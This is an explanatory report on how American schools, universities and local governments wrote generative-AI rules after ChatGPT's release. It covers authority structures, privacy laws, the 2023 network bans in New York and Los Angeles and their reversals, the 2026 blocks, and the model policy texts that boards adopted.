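# How schools, universities and local governments wrote their own generative AI rules

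## Who had to write the rules, and what kinds of rule they could write

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or audio in response to a request. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in late November 2022. Over the next three years, American school districts, universities, cities and counties wrote rules on how their students and staff could use such software, and most did so before any law set out how to write them. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, which are local public bodies that each operate a group of schools, usually under an elected board. No national ministry can write one rule for them all, so the result was a very large number of separate decisions, some made by individual teachers alone.

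Earlier programs could generate text, but *New AI, New Problems* (2023), an article from the University of Southern California, attributed ChatGPT's quick success to its conversational interface and its ability to recall earlier answers. Two weeks after the release, Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, called it "shockingly good at mimicking human writing" in almost any format. That was a problem for anyone who grades written work. Teachers had treated a competent essay written at home as fair evidence that the student could research and write. Copying from a website leaves an original for the teacher to find, and a ghostwriter costs money, but a chatbot produces new text in seconds.

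Institutions that hold personal records had a different problem, because whatever an employee types into a public chatbot goes to an outside company. A teacher who pastes in a pupil's file to get a summary has disclosed the file. In *How School Districts Are Crafting AI Policy on the Fly* (Prothero and Vilcarino, 2025), Tracey Metcalfe Rowley, who runs educational technology for the Tucson schools in Arizona, gave this as an example of how staff could break the law by accident.

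### Who holds authority

In a school district, the board hires a superintendent, who runs the schools day to day. Principals answer to the superintendent, and teachers answer to the principals. The Texas Association of School Boards, in *School Board Policy Versus Administrative Regulation*, advises its members to adopt policy in general terms and leave the "how" to the superintendent's staff, who write regulations.

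How fast a school district could move in 2023 depended partly on procedural rules, adopted decades earlier, about what a superintendent could do without waiting for a board meeting. These rules differ between districts. In South Dakota, Sioux Valley School District's *Development of Regulations* lets the superintendent make regulations where no policy exists, and the board can write a policy afterwards if it sees the need. Another district's *Development of Administrative Procedures* (1993) also lets the superintendent act without prior approval, unless the law requires a board vote or the board has asked for one. But a third district's *Review of Administrative Regulations* (1982) requires the board to approve regulations and handbooks before the schools use them.

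Principals also have some discretion. Under Sioux Valley School District's *Policy Implementation*, they set procedures for their own schools within the district's framework. Teachers have the narrowest authority, but they affect a pupil's homework most directly because they decide what help an assignment allows.

American universities divide authority by subject as well as by rank. The usual reference is the *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew up in 1966 with two associations representing institutions and their governing boards. Under this statement of principle, which has no legal force, the governing board has the final word, with few exceptions, and the president runs the institution on delegated authority. The faculty (academic staff) have primary responsibility for curriculum and methods of instruction.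 A board or president should overrule them on these matters only in exceptional circumstances, and should give reasons.

Faculty are mainly responsible for rules on AI in coursework, while the central offices that handle computing, purchasing and legal risk are mainly responsible for rules on which AI products may hold student records. Individual instructors often make the decisions about coursework. William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, has no single AI policy, and its *AI and Honor Code Advice for Faculty* leaves each instructor to decide what students may use.

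Cities and counties wrote their AI rules mainly as employers, for their own staff. Local laws and the budget are passed by an elected council or, in a county, a board of commissioners or supervisors. In many places an appointed manager runs the departments and issues directives to employees; elsewhere an elected mayor or county executive does. The IT department controls accounts, networks and much of the software buying, so in practice it can block an AI tool whether or not the council has acted.

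School systems in France and Australia are more centralised than in the United States. In France a national ministry sets the curriculum and employs most teachers, and in Australia each state's education department runs the public schools. One office in either country can make decisions for hundreds or thousands of schools on matters that an American state leaves to each district.

### The instruments, from law to syllabus

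These bodies could put an AI rule into several kinds of document. The table lists them roughly from most to least binding, with a typical speed for each.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How quickly it can change | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, a state legislature, a city council, or an agency with delegated power | Months to years | Loss of funding, fines or lawsuits, depending on the law |
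| Board policy | School board or university governing board | Weeks to months, with a formal vote | Discipline of staff or students |
| Administrative regulation | Superintendent, university president, city manager | Days to weeks, usually without a vote | The same discipline, if the regulation fits the policy above it |
| Handbook or integrity code | School administrators; in a university, often faculty and students together | Usually once a year | A failing grade, detention, suspension or a conduct hearing |
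| Guidance | A state agency, a district office, an IT department | The same day | Nothing by itself |
| Syllabus statement | The instructor | Each term, or for one assignment | A lower grade, or referral under the integrity code |

Law is the slowest of these. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began reviewing its children's privacy rule in July 2019, proposed changes in January 2024 and published them in April 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. ChatGPT appeared during this process. State legislatures can move faster, though by October 2025 only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to have comprehensive AI policies.

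In practice, most districts chose between policy and guidance. A board policy is a rule that the governing board formally adopts, and it binds staff and students until the board changes it. Guidance is published advice that is not binding by itself. Arlington Public Schools in Virginia chose guidance. According to Prothero and Vilcarino, a steering committee there meets at least every other week, and several employees can edit the web page immediately, without further approval. Tucson chose both, with a short policy that the board must vote on every year and longer guidelines that staff can revise between votes.

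People in the field disagree about how much the label matters. Bree Dusseault of the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research centre at Arizona State University, told Prothero and Vilcarino that formality matters less than giving schools some direction. An opinion column in Education Week (2026) disagreed, arguing that many students and teachers see guidelines as flexible or temporary. Dusseault is probably right about teachers who just want to know what to do. The column's argument is stronger when somebody ignores the advice, because a district that wants to punish the conduct needs a binding rule that also covers it.

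Guidance can be advisory even when a law requires an agency to write it. A 2025 state act required the Illinois State Board of Education (ISBE) to write AI guidance, but that guidance was only advice to districts.

A syllabus statement is the passage in a course outline that sets the AI rule for that course. It comes last in the table because it covers one course and one person can rewrite it. For students in that course, it has more force than guidance because it determines what help the integrity code permits. Stanford's Honor Code, which students first wrote in 1921, forbids "unpermitted academic aid". Since September 2023, it has also committed instructors to explain in their syllabi what is and is not permitted, as Stanford Teaching Commons' *Academic Honesty and Stanford's Honor Code* sets out.

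Universities need a default rule for when an instructor says nothing about AI. William & Mary asks its faculty to tell students that AI is unauthorised unless the instructor has explicitly allowed it, and that using it anyway may violate the honour code. Stanford adopted its default on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and still listed it as current in a presentation for department chairs and deans (Stanford University, 2025).

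### What already applied

Institutions already had rules to build on. School districts had acceptable use policies, which govern how people may use an institution's computers and networks. In autumn 2023, the education nonprofit Digital Promise talked to ten districts that were revising theirs. Its *How School Districts are Integrating Generative AI into their Policies* (2024) reports that none had yet added generative AI to the policy, and quotes one district leader complaining of "something from 1982 holding us back". The ten belonged to the League of Innovative Schools network, so the average district was probably no further along.

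Schools and universities also had rules against plagiarism and cheating, which forbid passing off someone else's work as one's own and taking unauthorised help. Every state has a public-records law, which lets people request documents that government bodies hold, subject to exceptions. These documents can include a city employee's exchange with a chatbot about city business.

Three federal laws matter most for schools. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) requires schools and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education to let parents see their children's education records, and bars them from releasing those records without written consent unless an exception applies. The parents' rights pass to the student at eighteen or on entering college. An education record is material directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone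 acting for it.

The exception that matters for AI covers "school officials", which the Department of Education reads to include outside software companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026). The company must do a job that the school would otherwise give to employees, and the school must determine that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records. The company must also handle the records under the school's direct control and use them only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them. A contract can establish that control, and sometimes the company's terms of service can too. A district with a signed agreement could therefore let an AI company process student records, but a teacher with a free personal account would struggle to meet the conditions.

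Parents cannot sue a school under FERPA. Instead, the Department of Education investigates and can ultimately withdraw funding. Courts therefore seldom interpret the law in direct disputes with schools, and many questions about software remain unanswered. The National Education Association's *AI Policy Overview of Federal Regulations* (2025), from the largest American teachers' union, notes that the last changes to the FERPA regulations came before technology was widespread in classrooms. The union warns that even an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, may breach FERPA, since it can send a student's work to a third party. The Congressional Research Service also cites a Vermont ruling that found courts "sharply divided" on whether FERPA overrides public-records laws.

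The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from such children. These companies must notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting the information. The act does not mention schools, as K-12 Dive notes, but it affects what they can buy. In January 2024 the FTC proposed an explicit exception allowing schools to authorise the collection in place of parents. It left the exception out of the 2025 amendments to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to the FERPA regulations. The FTC continued to apply its existing guidance, and a district choosing an AI tool for ten-year-olds had nothing firmer to rely on.

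Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA), schools and libraries that take federal discounts on internet access must filter certain images and enforce an internet safety policy. Schools must also monitor what minors do online. USAC, the company that administers the discounts, adds in *CIPA* that a district must hold at least one public hearing or meeting on the policy, but that federal rules don't require another when the district amends the policy. Local authorities decide what else is inappropriate for minors.

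CIPA requires filters to block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or harmful to minors, according to the FCC's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*. The law did not require anyone to block a chatbot that produced only text, but because of it, districts already had filters running when some decided to block ChatGPT in its first months.

When state education departments began to advise districts on AI, they referred them to existing rules. Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for AI Policy Development* (2024) includes reaffirming existing policies, along with FERPA, CIPA and COPPA, among its guiding principles. Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Policy & Governance* asks administrators to review their current policies, including the code of conduct, for gaps.

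### A pupil, an essay question and a chatbot

Suppose a pupil pastes an essay question into a chatbot and hands in the answer. The school's acceptable use policy applies if the pupil used a school laptop or the school network, but probably not if the pupil used a phone at home. FERPA restricts what schools release, so it does not apply to the pasting, though it might apply later if the teacher uploads the essay to a detector. COPPA applies to the chatbot company, and only if the pupil is under 13. The filter that CIPA requires does not cover text.

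Rules on cheating and plagiarism cover answers copied from AI even when they don't mention AI. A federal court in Massachusetts considered a similar case. In December 2023, Hingham High School found that two pupils had copied text from Grammarly, a writing tool with generative AI, into a history project without credit. The school gave both pupils failing grades on parts of the project and gave one of them a Saturday detention. That pupil's parents sued, arguing that the handbook had not expressly prohibited what he did.

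Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to order the school to undo the penalties while the case went on. The judge thought the existing bans on plagiarism and "unauthorized use of technology" were enough to cover wholesale, uncredited copying. He added that a school may punish misconduct even if no existing rule names it. The school had given pupils a one-page document on AI in English class, which the parents argued was not school policy. Levenson did not need to decide whether it was, because the school had disciplined the boy under the handbook. The ruling was preliminary, and the facts were strongly against the pupil, whose project cited books that do not exist.

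The older rules were much less useful for judging anything short of copying. The history teacher testified that she had allowed AI for brainstorming a topic but not for notes or the script, and that limit came from her and the contest's guidance, not from the handbook. Hingham's paragraph on cheating did not cover whether a pupil could ask a chatbot for an outline, or for corrections to a draft, and then write the essay. The school named AI in the next year's edition of the handbook.

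## The first bans of 2023 and why many were lifted

The quickest way for a school district to respond to ChatGPT was to add it to the district's existing web filter, which a technician could do without a board vote. Most of what newspapers called bans were network blocks, which stop a website from opening on an institution's devices or network but not elsewhere.

### What a block can reach

When someone opens a web page, the filter checks the site's domain name against a list before allowing the connection. Administrators can add names by hand. Filter companies also sort sites into categories, such as gambling or games, so a district can block a whole category with one setting.

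A filter on a school's network covers every device using the school wifi, including pupils' own phones, while one installed on a school laptop keeps working when the pupil takes the laptop home. Los Angeles Unified School District uses Lightspeed, which stops the district's Chromebooks from opening any site or app categorised as an AI tool (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*). The block also works on a family computer if the pupil signs in with a district profile. The district cannot control access if the pupil signs in any other way at home or uses a phone on mobile data.

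AI built into other products is also hard to block. If a school's reading program adds a chatbot, the chatbot often runs from the same address as the program, so a filter that blocked one would block both. Somebody has to switch the chatbot off inside the program. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that New York City officials said in September 2026 that they were doing this for 38 programs, but did not name them. The officials had also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using. Built-in AI mattered less in early 2023, because few school products contained a chatbot.

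### New York City's restricted list

On 3 January 2023 the education department of New York City, the largest school district in the United States, confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. A spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to learning and concerns about the "safety and accuracy of content", and added that quick answers do not build critical thinking. Her published statement did not mention cheating or pupils' data. But cheating became the standard explanation, and Klein (2023), in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, gives it as the district's reason.

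Objections came at once. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, told Chalkbeat that people had said the same about Google fifteen or twenty years earlier. He thought a class could start from the chatbot's answer to an essay question and work out how to improve it. In *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2023), some experts said other districts would be making a huge mistake if they copied New York. One of them, the assessment researcher Andreas Oranje, called the block an understandable "knee-jerk reaction".

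On 18 May, New York City's schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard* (2023) that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers. He still thought the initial caution was justified. He promised teachers a toolkit for starting classroom discussions about AI and a shared collection of what schools had found.

Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported the same day that the city had lifted its ban, though Banks had not quite said so. He explained that the department had put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites, which also included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that schools had to request access for staff and students, but he announced no change to the list. When Klein asked the department whether some restriction would remain, it did not reply before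 her article appeared. In September, ChatGPT was still on the list and schools could still ask to unlock it, according to City & State's *New York City schools are embracing AI. Lawmakers had some questions* (2023). City & State described this arrangement as the result of the reversal, but by Banks's account it had existed from the start.

The "ban" was partly a requirement to ask permission, and its reversal was largely a change of attitude. In January, a spokesperson had said that schools could request access if they planned to study the technology behind the chatbot. By May, Chancellor Banks was encouraging teachers and students to explore it, which presumably made a request easier to justify. The January restriction probably discouraged more use than its terms required, since a teacher who had read only the headlines would not have known that schools could ask. Banks conceded that the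 restriction had signalled "fear and risk", and counted more than 1,000 news articles about it.

### What became of the policy lab

On 4 October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab, a project with the education nonprofit InnovateEDU to work out rules for AI in teaching and school management. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that the lab's questions included privacy, cybersecurity, lesson planning and whether students could ethically use ChatGPT for assignments. The lab would also be the hub of a network of about 15 districts, and any district could use its materials, such as sample letters to families.

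City officials had already told council members about the project at a September hearing. The lab was to launch in 2024 with an open policy toolkit, according to the New York City Council's *Chair Gutierrez and Joseph Lead Hearing on AI, Emerging Technology* (2023). City & State reported that the department intended to finish the toolkit by June 2024.

The network grew. El Segundo, a California district, announced its own lab in December 2023 (Lucariello, 2023, *El Segundo Unified School District to Establish AI Policy Lab*), and Atlanta Public Schools joined in November 2024 (Atlanta Public Schools, 2024). New York's own teachers got much less from it. Chalkbeat's *Some NYC teachers experiment with AI-powered tools, while Education Department develops guidelines* (2024) reported that they were still waiting for concrete guidance in October 2024, four months after the toolkit was due. Banks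 had just left office and had spent his last day as chancellor at a meeting of an AI advisory council. James Randle, a social studies teacher in Queens, was paying for an AI essay grader himself, without a schoolwide contract.

Some schools wrote their own rules while they waited. Route Fifty (2026) reported that a committee at one school, whose members had substitutes covering their classes, wrote a 12-page draft banning unsupervised use of generative AI for all schoolwork. The department also had drafts, some from before Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, according to Government Technology. But it published no citywide guidance until 24 March 2026. Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* credits that guidance to the department's AI task force, with input from an outside council that included Google and OpenAI, and does not mention the lab.

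### Other early bans

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, before New York did. Seattle and Oakland, California, followed, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). Most districts did not block it. Of the eight other large districts that Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* covered in January 2023, only Los Angeles and Baltimore County had blocked the site. Chicago and Prince George's County, Maryland, were reviewing it, and Philadelphia had left it accessible.

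A district could block ChatGPT without adopting a formal policy. Baltimore County's school district said that it had "not created or changed policy" because of ChatGPT, but had blocked the site on student devices and browsers. *How Districts Are Responding to AI*, a review of the 2022–23 school year by the Center on Reinventing Public Education, found that most districts had avoided taking a districtwide position. The review relied on district communications and press coverage, so it would have missed a filter setting that nobody announced. Keith Ross, who runs information technology for the schools in Walla Walla, Washington, said in Government Technology's *Walla Walla Schools to Repeal Ban on ChatGPT and Embrace It* that he believed "just about everyone" was blocking ChatGPT. The published evidence doesn't support him, but nobody had a full count.

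Some bans outside the United States covered far more schools at once. In early 2023, every Australian state except South Australia blocked ChatGPT in its public schools. Sciences Po in Paris and the University of Hong Kong made rules about students' conduct instead of relying on a filter.

| Institution | Start | Scope and wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Unified | December 2022 | All district networks and devices, to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted" | Considered a more permissive policy in August 2023; later allowed supervised use from age 13; blocked generative AI for students in September 2026 |
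| New York City | January 2023 | Department networks and devices; schools could request access | Chancellor changed course in May 2023; site still on the restricted list that September; blocked for students in September 2026 |
| Walla Walla, Washington | February 2023 | District devices | Lifted by September 2023 |
| New South Wales, Queensland, Tasmania, Victoria and Western Australia | Early 2023 | Public school networks and devices | Eased from 2024, after ministers agreed a national framework |
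| Sciences Po, Paris | 27 January 2023 | No use in written work or presentations without acknowledgement, except in supervised coursework | The rule allowed supervised use from the start |
| University of Hong Kong | 17 February 2023 | No AI tools in classes, coursework or assessment without the instructor's prior written permission | Temporary; the university supplied AI tools to staff and students from September 2023 |

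The universities' rules applied wherever a student was working, including at home on a private laptop. But a university can enforce a conduct rule only if it finds out that a student broke it, whereas a filter blocks access without anyone having to suspect a student. Both universities also let instructors allow AI, much as New York let schools request access.

In Australia, the state blocks applied only to government schools. Private schools made their own decisions, so two pupils in the same suburb could have different access in class.

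### Why officials changed course

Banks's article was about what schools would miss if they kept their distance from the technology. He did not give easy evasion as a reason, though it is the obvious explanation for the reversals. Chalkbeat noted in its first report that New York's students could still reach ChatGPT on other devices and networks. Karli Hart, an English teacher at Walla Walla High School, told the Whitman Wire, a student newspaper, that she had caught students using it during the ban there.

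Teachers' influence is better documented. Banks wrote that his team had consulted educators across the city, many of whom had come to AI through a computer science programme. He described a Queens middle school where students debated prejudice in AI and checked ChatGPT's answers for accuracy, while teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading. Leigh Ann DeLyser, head of the computer science education nonprofit CSforAll, told Klein that seeing it work in one school had given the system's leaders confidence. Her organisation promotes this kind of teaching, so she had a reason to favour that explanation, but her account matches what Banks wrote.

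Banks acknowledged that his team had begun discussions with technology industry leaders, and by September the department was piloting an AI teaching assistant with Microsoft. The companies had a commercial interest, but the contacts do not show that any of them asked for the reversal or obtained it. In June 2026 a spokesperson for a later chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said that the previous administration had "hit the gas on AI" without genuine family engagement, News 12 New York reported. Samuels was facing parents angry about AI at the time and had reason to distance himself from his predecessors.

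The record contains little evidence that employers pressed schools for access to AI. Officials, including Banks and Walla Walla's technology specialist, Carrie LaRoy, said they expected pupils to need AI at work, but neither Banks nor LaRoy described an employer asking for it.

Banks wanted AI's benefits shared so that socioeconomic gaps did not widen. A related argument, which Banks did not make himself, is that a block most affects pupils whose only computer belongs to the school, because school filters don't stop others from using AI at home.

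### The case for blocking first

The best defence of the early blocks is that they gave districts time to plan. A district can remove a filter setting in minutes, but it cannot so easily undo a year of homework that pupils did not write. Ross said that Walla Walla had blocked ChatGPT to "get out ahead of it" and work out how to support it. The district set up a committee of about 16 teachers in April to draft policies and procedures, and lifted the ban by September. By then the high school's English department let students use AI only when the teacher allowed it. Ross told the Whitman Wire that he was "a little bit embarrassed" about the block, while his colleague LaRoy called it necessary.

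New York is weaker evidence for this defence, since almost three years passed between Banks's article and the first citywide guidance.

In early 2023, school districts could not count on their states for advice. That February, the journalist Jason Koebler filed 60 public-records requests with state education departments and a few large districts for their material on ChatGPT. His May 2025 article for 404 Media, *American Schools Were Deeply Unprepared for ChatGPT, Public Records Show*, describes the response as "a total crapshoot". Some states said they had not thought about ChatGPT. Others brought in consultants, some openly in favour of AI, who largely encouraged teachers to use it. One California official told a correspondent, "I have never heard of ChatGPT prior to your email," according to Slashdot's summary of the article.

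Some of the replies are public. An official in Alaska found no documents or emails about ChatGPT and suggested asking the local districts (Koebler, 2023, *ChatGPT (Alaska Department of Education)*). Pennsylvania's department had no matching records either (Koebler, 2023, *ChatGPT (Pennsylvania Department of Education)*). The lack of records means that these departments had written nothing a superintendent could use, though their staff may have discussed ChatGPT.

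Privacy and age limits were also unsettled. OpenAI's terms at first required users to be 18, so a high school that had a class use ChatGPT in January 2023 would have been asking most of its pupils to break them. The company did not allow users aged 13 to 17, with a parent's permission, until March 2023. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company did not check ages. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

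New York had particular reason to worry about student privacy. Two large data breaches had exposed students' information, and software chosen by individual schools, including free software, did not always go through the city's security checks, according to the New York City Council. Los Angeles paused its own chatbot in 2024 after the company that built it collapsed, amid concerns about its handling of student data, Chalkbeat reported. Privacy is a good argument for a block, but neither New York nor Los Angeles gave it as a reason in the statements they made when they imposed theirs.

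It is much harder to say whether the blocks reduced use or protected learning. Banks cited no measurement of either when he changed course, and the Walla Walla officials spoke from experience. Gallagher and Cottingham report in *The Urgent Need to Update District Policies on Student Use* that, in a national survey, 33 per cent of students aged 12 to 17 and 51 per cent of educators had used ChatGPT for school in 2022–23. Those figures cover the period of the bans but do not compare places with and without a block. A useful study would have to make that comparison and count use at home, since a block could simply move use there from the classroom. Australia, where one state allowed access and five blocked it, offered a fair setting for such a study.

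### Blocks return in 2026

In September 2026 the two largest American districts went back to blocking generative AI tools. Los Angeles blocked them on district devices for an estimated 378,000 students, in what Mills Rodrigo describes as a one-year moratorium. Its previous policy had let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Staff announced the change at the first meeting of a committee the board had set up to recommend an AI policy, and board members on the committee had not expected it, according to Dale. As in 2022, the district changed its filter before the board had a policy.

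New York announced its own restrictions the same day, including a block on ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*).

In 2023 officials imposed the blocks on their own initiative, and some teachers argued against them. By 2026 organised parents and teachers in both cities were demanding a moratorium. Restoring access will therefore be harder than it was for Banks, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt. The Los Angeles committee has meetings scheduled until April 2027. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, told Dale that she broadly agreed with the restrictions but did not expect the pause to be permanent.

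## Where the wording of school policies came from

School boards need a written text to vote on a policy. Many began with wording that a school boards' association, a company, a nonprofit or a state agency had already prepared, and some changed only a few lines of it.

### From first request to board vote

Sometimes the school board asks for a policy. In August 2025, the elected School Committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a resolution calling for "thoughtful, age-appropriate engagement with AI tools". Until then, each school had regulated AI on its own, according to Cambridge Day's *School leaders in Cambridge move on AI policy* (2025). Elsewhere, a superintendent, a technology office or an outside consultant may start the process.

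A committee usually does the next part of the work. George Mason University's *District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground* (2026), based on interviews in summer 2025 with nine leaders from seven districts in northern and central Virginia, describes steering committees of very different sizes. One began with five people and grew to include school administrators and nearly every central office department. A smaller district had staff from every school on its committee. Another district had 40 educators test the ten AI tools it was considering, and set up a separate committee of parents to advise on educational technology.

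In these accounts, the committees spent at least as much effort on reviewing products as on wording policies. In one district, a teacher who wants a new tool sends a request to the AI committee, which considers the cost, whether the tool is practical and whether the district already has something similar. If the committee agrees, an instructional coordinator writes a letter explaining why teachers need the tool. The district's lawyers then use that letter and existing compliance policies to negotiate a contract with the company.

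Lawyers' changes to the policy itself are harder to see, because boards publish the text they adopt but seldom the advice behind it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a sample policy from the law firm F3 Law, gives some idea of them. It defines personally identifiable information, allows a principal to cancel a student's AI privileges after a violation, and refers to the board's policies on discipline, suspension and due process. A teacher drafting alone might well leave out those references, which the district would need if a family challenged a punishment. The firm labels the sample a summary and not legal advice, so a board that adopts it still needs its own lawyer.

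The Virginia districts were guided by documents including FERPA, COPPA and CIPA, a presidential order on AI education and the state's own AI framework. Leaders found the framework too general. One complained that the state education department had encouraged AI "without real guidance" on how to balance it against security, ethical and legal concerns. All seven districts were already using AI. The interviewees whose jobs George Mason University mentions held senior technology posts, so the interviews are little evidence of how teachers or board members saw the drafting.

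Many Virginia districts still had no policy a year later. George Mason University's *AI Governance in Virginia's Public Schools* (2026) covers 50 districts, of which 19 had published a policy and 27 had published guidelines.

When a board adopts a policy, it commonly discusses the text at one meeting and votes at a later one. Hopewell Valley, in New Jersey, was able to finish in less than five weeks because a company had written nearly all of the text. The board's policy committee reviewed the draft on 13 February 2025, the full board gave it a first reading on 24 February, the committee looked at it again on 3 March, and the board adopted it on 17 March.

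### The suppliers

In late 2023, 79 per cent of 924 educators surveyed by the EdWeek Research Center said their districts had no clear AI policy. Klein (2024), in *Schools Are Taking Too Long to Craft AI Policy*, found some district leaders waiting to see whether their state or the federal government would act first. Bree Dusseault of the Center on Reinventing Public Education told Klein that superintendents wanted support and would take it from "a trusted nonprofit".

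TeachAI became the most widely cited nonprofit source. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, launched it in May 2023 with the testing organisation ETS, the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. GeekWire reported that the project would also bring together leaders from Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and OpenAI. TeachAI released its guidance toolkit on 17 October 2023, with input and review from policymakers, teachers and "leading tech organizations", according to its *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit* (2023).

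*AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (Yongpradit, Vachatimanont and colleagues, 2023) lists writers from Code.org, the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), Digital Promise, the European EdTech Alliance and the research centre Policy Analysis for California Education. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit it and share their version on the same terms. The most useful part for someone drafting a policy is TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, which has seven guiding principles, lists of responsible and prohibited uses, and notes on where to add local details. TeachAI calls it an illustration and "not a definitive model".

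CoSN, an association for people who run school technology, also worked on a checklist of 93 questions with the Council of the Great City Schools, which represents large urban districts. The questions include whether the district has a dedicated point person for AI and whether it requires vendors to ensure that their algorithms are free from bias. The checklist contains no policy text, so a committee has to make its own decisions before it can write a policy, which takes longer than pasting in a sample.

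School boards' associations supply the policy text, usually numbered to fit the manuals their members already use. The Minnesota School Boards Association's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is Model Policy 625. The Missouri School Boards' Association (2024) text provides for an "AI coordinator", an "AI Use Plan", a yearly review of AI use and an annual update for parents. Good Morning America reported that Michelle Dirksen, the technology director of Hancock Place, a St. Louis district of nearly 1,300 children, described her district's policy to ABC News in the same terms. The district probably took its policy from the association.

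A state agency can also borrow wording from an association. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce wrote its *AI in Education Model Policy* for districts to adopt. The model policy credits the Ohio School Boards Association's sample policy for its definition of an AI tool.

Commercial policy services do similar work for client districts and send them new text when the law or technology changes. In New Jersey, Strauss Esmay Associates competes with the state's school boards' association, NJSBA, which has its own model AI policy. Berlin Township Board of Education's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) differs from the Strauss Esmay policy in both number and wording.

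The national suppliers are connected. TeachAI's *Steering Committee* lists CoSN, the Council of the Great City Schools and the National School Boards Association as advisers. eSchool News' *Big Deals* (2024) reports that fourteen organisations led the writing of TeachAI's policy ideas for governments in 2024, including CoSN, the National School Boards Association and the teachers' union, the National Education Association (NEA). A district that compared the toolkit with the checklist was therefore consulting some of the same people through both documents.

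### New Jersey's Policy 2365, clause by clause

Hopewell Valley's policy is numbered 2365 and refers to "Policy Alert 234". Both come from Strauss Esmay Associates' *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a four-page template for boards to complete. It opens with definitions and a warning that AI output may be "inaccurate, inappropriate, or incomplete". It then requires students to follow an AI Plan written by the superintendent or a deputy. The template lists twelve optional topics for the plan, each with a space for a tick, and leaves two blank lines for the board's own additions.

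At least two other New Jersey districts adopted the same numbered policy. East Orange Board of Education's *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) follows a version from August 2024, four months older than the template above. South Orange-Maplewood Board of Education's *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) still contains the editing marks. The table shows both alongside Hopewell Valley's *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

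| Clause in the template | East Orange, September 2024 | Hopewell Valley, March 2025 | South Orange-Maplewood, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintendent writes the AI Plan with district staff and any AI coordinators | Same | Same | Adds teachers, senior leaders and students |
| Item 1: schools, departments and grades where staff may allow AI | Same | Not ticked | Same, not ticked |
| Item 2: when, how and to what extent staff may allow AI | Same | Adds its use in support plans for individual pupils | Same, not ticked |
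| Item 3: telling students the conditions for each assignment | Same | Ticked | Adds conditions in which students may not use AI |
| Item 5: informing parents and getting their consent each year | Same | Adds a reference to the acceptable use policies | Reworded to say that a student "may be permitted" to use AI |
| Item 9: list of approved AI platforms | Same | Ticked | Removed, to judge from the renumbering |
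| Other items, including banned uses, penalties, due process and citation | Same | Ticked | Same, not ticked |
| Items 13 and 14: blank lines | None | One new rule on confidential information | Left blank |
| Instruction to "select the options below" | None | Left in | Left in |

Hopewell Valley's longest addition is item 13, which prohibits sharing sensitive information with AI, including health records, security credentials and copyrighted content. It is the only item in the list that sets a rule rather than naming a subject for the superintendent's plan. Read literally, the rule would bar a student from pasting a textbook paragraph into a district-approved chatbot.

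South Orange-Maplewood changed more of the wording but ticked none of the options, so it is arguably unclear which topics its plan has to cover. The board presumably meant all the topics it left in, since it had removed one. According to Griffin's *SOMSD Adopts Policy to Regulate Student Use of Generative AI*, board president Nubia DuVall Wilson said that the district's policy consultants, Strauss Esmay, had recommended the text and that the board had adapted it in close consultation with curriculum administrators. The district had already added some wording about AI to its plagiarism policy in 2023.

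All three boards kept the template's last paragraph, which lets the superintendent revise or suspend any provision that no longer suits the schools and then ask the board to ratify the change. Like the template, their policies cover only student use. DuVall Wilson expected separate wording for staff to come later. Tracey Metcalfe Rowley of the Tucson schools complained to Education Week in 2025 that many districts' policies cover only students, and the same gap came up in the Virginia interviews.

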